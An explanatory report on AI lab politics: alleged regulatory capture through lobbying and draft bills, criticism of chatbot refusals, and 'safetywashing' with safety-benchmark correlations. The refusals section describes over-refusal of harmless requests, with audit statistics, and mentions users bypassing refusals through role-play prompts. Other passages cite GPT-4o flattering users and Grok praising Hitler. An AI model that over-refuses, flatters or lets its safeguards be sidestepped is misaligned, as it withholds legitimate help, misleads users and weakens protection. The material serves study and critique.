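A useful way to assess the charge is to look at whom the labs' proposals would affect. A rule that every model above a certain size must pass a safety test applies to American and Chinese companies alike, at least on paper. Chip restrictions hurt only the Chinese companies, and the labs would gain from them even if the restrictions did nothing for safety. There are also good reasons to treat open-weight models differently, since users can remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and publish the altered version. Catherine Flick, who teaches ethics at the University of Staffordshire,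 thinks the harm from such versions outweighs their value to security researchers.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, which sells data to investors, told the Los Angeles Times that the large labs are creating a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chipmakers. If he is right, smaller companies will struggle to raise money. That would harm competition, but it would not be regulatory capture, because it does not depend on regulation.

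### One start-up and one lab under the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. The bill classifies developers by size, which makes it a good test of the claim that safety rules crush small companies.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if its revenue was above $5 billion and its spending above $10 billion.

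A hypothetical start-up has trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. Over three years, it has earned $20 million and spent $600 million, while a hypothetical frontier lab has earned $30 billion and spent $40 billion.

| Duty under the July bill | Start-up | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department | Yes | Yes |
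| Obey an emergency order to suspend a model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | Yes |
| Give a government-licensed evaluator continuing access | No | Yes |

If the last three duties together cost $20 million a year, the lab would pay 0.2% of its average annual revenue. The start-up, if it had to comply, would pay three times its average annual revenue. A single rule for everybody would therefore do what Ng and Andreessen feared, but the bill's tiers prevent this. Most start-ups would face no duties because they never train a model of this size.

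The start-up would move up a tier once it had both passed $50 million in revenue and spent $1 billion in three years. It would then usually have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The cost of an audit would be unlikely to stop a company that had spent that much from competing.

The full text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less reassuring about open-weight models. Developers must count both the original training and any later modification when deciding whether a model is large enough to be covered. A start-up that slightly modifies someone else's very large open-weight model might therefore become a frontier developer, though the wording is unclear. Publishing a model's parameters can also require a new risk assessment under the bill. This is sensible because published parameters can't be recalled, but it gives developers who publish them an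 extra duty.

The Commerce Department could raise the size thresholds, which would exempt more companies, but only Congress could lower them. A lab trying to bring its smaller rivals under the rules would want the opposite.

Anthropic's own proposal is a little harder on newcomers than the FRONTIER Act. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, recommended rules for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual research and development spending above $1 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A new lab that trained such a model and spent $1.2 billion a year on research and development would therefore have the same duties as Anthropic, even with no product. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have only the lightest duties because it had no revenue. Anthropic would gain from burdening such a competitor. But a lack of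 sales does not make a dangerous model safer, and a company with that budget can afford an auditor.

### Lobbying in Brussels and Sacramento

There is more evidence that labs have tried to avoid or soften binding rules. In June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, Billy Perrigo of Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, citing documents he had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In one of them, a paper from September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI replied that European officials had asked for its views and that it still supported the act's aims.

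OpenAI's position was defensible, because the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and the second use is much riskier. But the position was hard to reconcile with OpenAI telling senators that such models might need a licence. OpenAI also did not escape regulation, since the final act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the European thresholds are lower than the American ones, and European officials can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

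In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write safety protocols and be able to shut their models down. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, though they should have welcomed it if they wanted rules that only rich companies could follow. OpenAI said that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate the risks from such models.

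Anthropic gave the bill cautious support in August, after lawmakers had weakened it. Anthropic's main objection had been to pre-harm enforcement, which lets the state punish a developer for poor precautions before anybody is hurt. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company liked how the bill tied safety protocols to liability but was still concerned that some pre-harm enforcement remained. A company can reasonably worry that officials will enforce the wrong precautions in a young field, but punishing a developer after a catastrophe is of little use.

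Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, which is mainly about disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. A California State Assembly analysis lists several changes that softened SB 53 before it passed. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and excused developers from publishing risk assessments of models they use internally, requiring confidential summaries to the state's emergency office instead. The analysis does not establish that any lab asked for these changes.

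*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a subtler way of avoiding binding rules. It draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing programs designed to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding a law from changing it, and saw lobbying as the main way to change it. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies' safety methods can also help change the law.

Their main example is testing models for dangerous abilities. Labs developed many of the tests, so lawmakers turn to the labs for expertise. The labs say that the science is young and that improving the tests would be better than passing detailed laws. Meanwhile, they offer voluntary commitments based on the tests. In his response to SB 1047, Amodei called the youth of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had told the US government that it should concentrate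 on developing these "nascent" tests.

Yew and Judge add that the methods may work and that companies may describe them honestly. That makes their argument hard to disprove, because a company that sincerely thought the tests were immature would behave the same way. Their argument would be more convincing if the labs kept asking for delay as the tests improved. But by 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for federal laws that would require outside testing.

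### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

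The voluntary accord is a good example of what Yew and Judge describe, since six companies got public credit for caution without accepting a duty a court could enforce. But the labs are not solely to blame for its weakness. Trump had opposed new AI regulation for months, so a voluntary accord may have been all he would sign. OpenAI's representatives had told reporters that independent auditors were needed if the government would not regulate.

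The labs' choosing their own auditors is harder to excuse. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests some of the labs' models. Two days before the signing, the Los Angeles Times reported his observation that the companies wanted to set their own terms for audits and pick their own evaluators, and were not asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator that has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so he has an interest in how the labs choose. He also knows better than most people what an evaluator needs to stay independent.

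### Anthropic's draft bill

Both leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, published plans for federal legislation in June. OpenAI released its plan on June 2, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework followed. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* argued that the company had timed its framework to influence a fast-moving debate, while it was preparing to sell shares and fighting the Pentagon in court.

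On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the company had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Many safety advocates were furious about the bill, mainly because it was weaker than both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own framework.

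| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | The developer hires one; the government should explore licences, ratings and random assignment | The largest developers hire one that the government has licensed | The developer hires one; evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Halting a dangerous model | Several options, some through the courts | The Commerce Department issues an order, which the developer can challenge | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court |
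| Updating the rules | An agency reviews each year which developers are covered | The Commerce Department sets minimum standards | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Bars new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state laws in the same areas and stops states from suspending models |

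In every version, the lab chooses its own evaluator and may pay it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government can revoke the licence of an evaluator that loses its independence or misses serious problems, but Anthropic's draft has no licences. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects auditors to compete by offering labs the easiest inspection at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of this "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that an agency assign highly rated evaluators at random, but its draft includes no part of that proposal.

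The procedure for stopping a model drew even more anger. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

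Some complaints about the draft also apply to the bill its critics prefer, the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones objected that the draft would let the government act only against a risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only through the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures, and it too leaves Commerce as the only federal body that can restrict a model on these grounds. Anthropic took its figures from California law, but they are still very high. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic, noted in his reply to the company that the Hugging Face break-in would not have reached them.

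### Which state laws would lapse

The charge of capture best fits the draft's preemption provisions, under which federal law would have overridden state laws. The draft would have displaced most of SB 53 and of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, along with SB 315 in Illinois. States would have kept their laws on child safety and civil rights. The July version of the FRONTIER Act targeted the same three statutes, so Anthropic was not the first to propose preempting them.

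Anthropic's draft went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Eight states were already suing OpenAI to halt tests of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

In June, Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) had reported that Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that by this standard the draft should not have overridden any state law. Bores was defending his own law, but the comparison in the table supports his argument.

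Some observers partly defended the draft. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and said that no other frontier lab had offered as much. He also suggested an honest reason for its weakest parts, which is that someone who takes safety seriously might still not trust this president with emergency powers over AI companies (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic had particular cause for distrust. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the administration had banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

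Anthropic more likely wanted protection from governments in general than from the president alone. Fear of the president explains why it wanted a court to decide, but not why it wanted to stop California or New York from acting, since he does not control them. The need for Republican votes does not fully explain the clause either, because Obernolte had already put his name to a bill without it. Protection from governments is an ordinary commercial aim, and pursuing it is what critics mean when they say that labs use safety bills to limit regulation.

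Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said the draft was an early discussion text and that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass an AI law that put no limits on state or federal regulation. He conceded the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also pointed out that the draft let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a big improvement on earlier proposals, but thought Anthropic still did not understand what was wrong with the rest.

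Mowshowitz had also objected to the timing, because he suspected an attempt to pass preemption while Republicans still controlled Congress. In November the Democrats won both houses, and Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's agreement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that somebody would still have to decide which laws count as stronger.

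The labs' response to Trahan's version will be better evidence than their earlier statements. The trade group that counted the state bills wants one national rulebook and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster growth. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions, but companies have a fair complaint about complying with many different laws. A lab could support Trahan's floor and ask for consistent reporting forms and deadlines across the states. A lab that opposes the floor altogether will be asking Congress to remove state protections that are stronger than the federal ones.

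## Chatbot refusals criticised as censorship and brand protection

Millions of people have had a chatbot refuse a request, and labs usually give safety as the reason. Critics say labs use the word to cover their own rules of taste and their fear of bad publicity as well as real dangers, and some call the refusals censorship.

### How refusing came to be called safety

A model that has learned only to predict text will continue a racist joke as readily as it will a shopping list. Labs turn it into an assistant partly by paying people to compare its answers and training it to give answers like the ones they prefer. By 2022 researchers described the goal as a model that was helpful and harmless. Declining to answer is the easiest way to be harmless, so researchers began to treat refusals as a sign of "safety", a word that labs also used for preventing catastrophe.

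In February 2023 OpenAI published part of the guidelines it gave to the people rating ChatGPT's answers. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) reported that OpenAI wanted the chatbot to stick to a script on "tricky topics" such as hate, violence and sex. A lab can have very different reasons for avoiding such topics. Refusing to help someone make a nerve agent may prevent deaths, while refusing to write an explicit love scene enforces a content rule and prevents little injury. Refusing to joke about a politician may mainly spare the company an embarrassing headline. Labs had reason to worry about headlines, since Microsoft had withdrawn its Tay chatbot within a day of its launch in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages.

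The user gets much the same apology in all three cases. This suits a lab that wants to present brand protection as public protection, but someone who has been refused a love scene in the name of safety has less reason to believe the next refusal is about anything serious.

### From ChatGPT to Goody-2

Users began complaining about ChatGPT's refusals soon after its launch in November 2022, and shared prompts that bypassed them by telling the model to play a character without rules. The complaints grew with the release of Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 that November. Programmers shared an exchange in which Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to "kill" Python processes, which means stopping running Python programs.

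Röttger, Kirk and colleagues had already begun to study such mistakes systematically. In *XSTest* (2023), they reported that Llama 2 in its original configuration dismissed questions such as how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". They blamed lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words that often appear in dangerous requests and misses what the sentence means. This explanation makes many of the silliest refusals look like accidents rather than attempts to suppress information.

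Fear of damage to their brands might still explain why labs tolerate accidental refusals, since a harmful answer can become a news story, while a needless refusal usually annoys only one user.

In February 2024 the artists Mike Lacher and Brian Moore satirised chatbot refusals with Goody-2, a chatbot that refused everything. Language Log's *Goody-2 and the Luddite Bots* (2024) quoted examples from Wired in which Goody-2 would not say why the sky is blue, in case somebody stared at the sun, and would not recommend boots because that might encourage overconsumption. In *GOODY-2*, Lacher boasted of a "groundbreaking 0% on accuracy tests" and reported more than half a million messages in the first two weeks. Slashdot's *Pranksters Mock AI-Safety Guardrails with New Chatbot 'Goody-2'* (2024) reported that Moore also discussed a very safe image generator, which its makers would want to produce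 either complete darkness or no image at all.

### "Woke AI"

Other critics complained that chatbots' refusals were politically biased. In early 2023, users shared screenshots in which ChatGPT wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but declined to write one praising Donald Trump. Elon Musk made the complaint a selling point, and xAI advertised its chatbot Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other systems rejected.

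These critics' best-known example came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse Vikings and American founding fathers. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. The company explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. It also said the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

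President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". One of its examples was a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. The order did not tell companies what to sell to the public, but the government is a large customer, so companies that want its business have a reason to adjust what their models say about politics. People who object to private censorship have at least as much reason to worry about officials deciding which answers are neutral.

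Removing rules does not make a chatbot neutral either. Two weeks before the order, Grok posted praise of Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted posts and apologised.

Complaints that a chatbot is useless and complaints that it is biased need different tests. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20 of 100 harmless requests from the left and 20 of 100 similar requests from the right. It is irritating but shows no bias in its refusals. If another chatbot refuses none of the requests from the left and four from the right, conservatives have a fair complaint, even though it refuses only 2% of requests overall.

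In November 2025, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, a test that gave models pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political positions. A model then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Grok 4 at 96%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic wrote the test and used its own model as the main grader, but it probably wasn't trying only to flatter itself, since it published a result in which two competitors did better.

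### Measuring over-refusal

The published version of the *XSTest* test suite (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) has 250 harmless prompts of ten types and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. aiXamine's *WildGuard*, which describes a similar test, gives "how to kill a Python process", which means stopping a program, as a harmless prompt that could mislead a model. A harmful counterpart would be "how to kill a person". A model over-refuses if it declines to answer the first question, and it complies with a harmful request if it gives a usable method in reply to the second.

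The tester repeats this over the whole set and calculates a refusal rate for each kind of prompt. A model that refuses 25 of the 250 harmless prompts has an over-refusal rate of 10%. If it also refuses 190 of the 200 harmful ones, it refuses 95% of what it should. Both rates matter, because Goody-2 would refuse every harmful prompt and so get a perfect score on a test that used only those.

Newer tests detect subtler failures. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) counts partial refusals separately and includes multi-turn conversations. In one, a model helping someone learn a language follows the earlier instructions but then refuses a harmless request.

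Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 open-weight models. They collected more than 7.1 million responses and used two other language models to classify each as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table gives results for five models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts built to test over-refusal, ordered from fewest unsafe answers to most.

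| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two failures had almost no correlation (−0.03), so a high refusal rate is no evidence that a model is safe.

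These are small models from 2024 and January 2025, and the audit included no closed frontier model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The two judges also agreed much more closely on over-refusal than on harmful answers, so the right-hand column is less certain.

In one audit's test about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Models in general were less reliable at blocking abuse of disabled people. A company trying to protect its brand might well train a model this way, since a racist or antisemitic answer is more likely to make the news than an ableist one. But the training data may instead have contained more examples of racial and religious abuse, and the audit's results cannot show which explanation is correct.

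Comparing refusal rates between groups can also mislead. Suppose a model refuses 90% of hateful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about one group are hateful, the model will refuse 56% of them. If 40% of the prompts about another group are hateful, it will refuse only 39%. The gap comes entirely from the prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's rate with the same mix of hateful and harmless prompts, which removes the gap in this example. A claim that a chatbot is politically biased because it refuses one side more often needs the same correction.

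### What the labs reply

The labs usually defend refusals by arguing that a filter cannot catch more harmful requests without also blocking more harmless ones. When abuse is rare, even a low error rate produces many false alarms, as with OpenAI's detector of GPT-2 text. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that about 0.51% of conversations in a week's sample concerned elections or voting, and that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules. In a million conversations, that is roughly 5,100 about elections and 20 that break the rules. A filter that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 1% of the other election conversations would also block about 51 harmless ones.

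This is a good reason to accept some false alarms, but it does not justify any particular number of them. Tightening a single filter reduces unsafe answers but increases refusals of harmless prompts, while a better model can improve on both. In the audit, Qwen refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama and also gave fewer unsafe answers.

Labs also say they have loosened their rules. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones did this much less often. In February 2025 OpenAI rewrote its published rules for model behaviour to put more weight on intellectual freedom. It introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 that August, training the model to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a flat refusal.

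In biology, however, Anthropic has mostly tightened its restrictions. NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning* reported that the company believed its 2025 models were too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, so it mainly tried to stop novices from recreating known weapons. It could no longer say its newest models were too weak, so it restricted a wide range of questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had also loosened biology safeguards on one public model during 2026.

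The best argument for these restrictions comes from cases like one Anthropic described in September 2026, in which its filter had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the application presented the researchers as civilians, although the work had links to a military institute. In another case, the filters kept a bird flu researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given only limited help.

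Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* emphasised that Anthropic did not know whether anyone in these cases intended to make a weapon. Research of this kind can also lead to vaccines. A refusal by one lab also has limited effect. The platform behind the chikungunya request automatically sent whatever Claude rejected to models with looser rules, and its operator later regained access under new identities.

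In October 2026 Anthropic admitted in its *Public Benefit Report* that its biological and cyber safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. Davis quoted the passage in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. False alarms had fallen, but "many legitimate researchers still encounter blocks". Anthropic's programmes give verified researchers and defenders more access, but some plans and platforms do not offer a review, and a review can take days or weeks. A security team under attack can't wait a week for permission to analyse the attacker's code.

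Brand protection does not explain these blocks very well. They annoy paying customers in fields Anthropic likes to advertise, and according to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei lists the biology filters among the choices that have cost the company most. Amodei also acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item on his list, and a lab would suffer if its model helped to start an epidemic. But when the possible harm is this serious, the public wants the lab to prevent it whatever the motive. Motive matters more when a chatbot refuses to write poems, jokes or love scenes, because the refusal prevents little harm and the company's image is often the main thing at stake.

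Labs can also restrict a model without having it refuse requests. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on its use for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company reversed the policy a day later, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". An open refusal at least lets users know to look elsewhere. A test like XSTest would also miss hidden limits, because it counts only refusals a judge can see.

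### Too strict and too permissive

Some users complained about refusals, while others argued that chatbots agreed to far too much. Families have sued AI companies over harm to children. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which OpenAI recognised could harm their mental health.

The two complaints conflict. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for people with mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He promised to relax the restrictions. No single level of strictness would have suited both groups, because people in either group can ask the same question. A question about extreme fasting, for example, might come from a student writing about hunger strikes or from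 a teenager with an eating disorder.

Instead of applying a single level of restriction, labs might do better to restrict each answer according to how much harm it is likely to do to the user or others, and to offer a safer kind of help wherever possible. The student would get the history and the medical risks, and the teenager would get support without a plan for eating less. Neither would get a bare refusal, which can also fail someone in distress. Labs would have little reason to refuse an adult a love scene or a joke about a senator, but good reason to refuse help with making a virus more contagious.

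Applying it requires knowing something about the user. Checking ages and identities takes everyone's time and reduces their privacy, and the student may not want a company to infer his state of mind from his questions. Warning signs may also appear only gradually. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that single-prompt tests cannot detect. A fairer test would simulate long conversations with users, some vulnerable and some not, and count both how often the chatbot wrongly withheld help and how often it gave help it should not have given.

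## Safetywashing and misleading claims of safety

AI labs apply the word "safe" to chatbots, research projects, test scores and their own companies. The label tends to help them with customers, regulators and recruits. Critics call this safetywashing when the label misleads people about what a lab has done.

### From hotel towels to AI labs

The word "safetywashing" comes from "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s. Hotels were asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet, and Westerveld concluded that businesses making such appeals often wanted higher profits. By 2019 people were accusing technology companies of "ethics washing". That April, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the phrase about AI ethics guidelines he had helped write for the European Commission. Other members of the expert group had softened his list of AI uses that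 Europe should never allow.

Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in a July 2022 LessWrong post. Alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend, was quickly attracting money and people, so Scholl expected more and more people to present their projects as better for alignment than they were. One reader replied that people in AI ethics were already talking about "safety-washing" in 2018, so Scholl probably popularised the word but didn't invent it.

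Six months later, *Beware safety-washing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defined safetywashing more broadly as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that a company makes safety a high priority. By this definition, a lab could safetywash without saying anything false about a product, for example by showing journalists a safety team that has little power inside the company.

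Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Scholl thought that some hotel signs came from people who sincerely cared, and that the signs probably did a little good. *Beware safety-washing* cites a Forbes article that sorted ethics washers into four groups: those who are ignorant, those who mean well but let their standards slip, those who spin the truth, and those who lie. All four can leave the public with the same false belief, so critics only have to show that a claim misleads. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy, since better measurement would correct only honest mistakes.

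A reader of the essay raised a more serious problem. Experts disagree about what makes AI safe, whereas anyone can measure an oil company's emissions. Someone who finds the arguments about extinction flimsy might spend a career preventing faulty medical diagnoses, and people who fear extinction could accuse him of safetywashing. The reader worried that the word would become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of safety. The author agreed that this was a danger. Critics can reduce the danger by saying which harm they mean and what the lab led people to believe about that harm.

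Safetywashing is different from "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. A company can do both, such as by selling a simple keyword filter as an intelligent system that keeps children safe.

### Capability research with a safety label

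Scholl's main example was a new company that planned to train language models to use every API in the world. An API lets one program give instructions to another, so such a model might book flights, move money or edit a database. The company called this the safest path to general intelligence. As Scholl understood the argument, the work would help with alignment because the company would collect feedback about what people wanted, and people often want AI to do more for them. He guessed the project would make advanced AI more dangerous overall, but admitted he knew only what was on the company's website.

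The usual reply is that some research improves both safety and capability. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it both less abusive and easier to sell. Even research on obedience may require a more capable model, because a model can't follow an instruction it doesn't understand.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ask whether a technique improves safety more than it improves a model's other properties. Scholl's company would pass that test if its feedback made models safer than those of an ordinary company automating the same software. If both companies would collect the same feedback and use it in the same way, investors and recruits learn nothing from the safety label.

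The paper also explains how misleading labels can arise without much lying. Work by a well-known safety researcher tends to count as safety work regardless of its content. Companies want good publicity, and academics want grants from funders who care about safety. Of these causes, only the desire for publicity is specific to companies, so some of the blame belongs to universities and foundations.

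One remedy was a questionnaire in which researchers explained how their paper would reduce existential risk. Colleagues of Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and is one of Ren's co-authors, defended it in the discussion under Scholl's post. A critic who had spent about two years on AI forecasting pointed to a questionnaire attached to a forecasting paper, in which the researchers argued that better forecasts would help political leaders through the turbulence caused by AI. He thought researchers could tell a similar story about nearly any AI paper. The defenders answered that a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack. That helps only if funders read the weak arguments and reject them.

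### Testing the safety tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Labs often cite higher scores on safety benchmarks as evidence of progress. Ren and colleagues suspected that many of these scores rise simply because models become more capable, and they tested this in three steps.

1. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
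2. They combined each model's 12 scores into one capability score. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, turned round where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. Then they calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

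They measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with five models.

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 (1st) | 71% (1st) | 48% (4th) |
| B | 2.5 (2nd) | 66% (2nd) | 62% (2nd) |
| C | 0.5 (3rd) | 52% (4th) | 40% (5th) |
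| D | −2.0 (4th) | 55% (3rd) | 75% (1st) |
| E | −5.0 (5th) | 38% (5th) | 55% (3rd) |

The comparison of capability with truthfulness starts by squaring the difference between each model's two ranks and adding up the results. Only C and D differ, by one place each, so the sum is 2. For five models, the correlation is 1 − (6 × sum ÷ 120), or 0.9. For jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, the sum is 26 and the correlation is −0.3.

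A lab that replaced model E with model A could advertise a rise in truthfulness from 38% to 71%, even if it had done no safety research. It would be less likely to advertise the drop in jailbreak resistance from 55% to 48%.

The real results varied just as widely. Ren and colleagues wrote correlations as percentages, so 82% means 0.82, and counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, their tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

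| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answering in ways people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
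| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on about half the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked general capability. These included ETHICS, which came from earlier work led by Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's co-authors. The benchmarks with negative correlations are at least as important for judging a lab's claims, because more capable models did worse on them.

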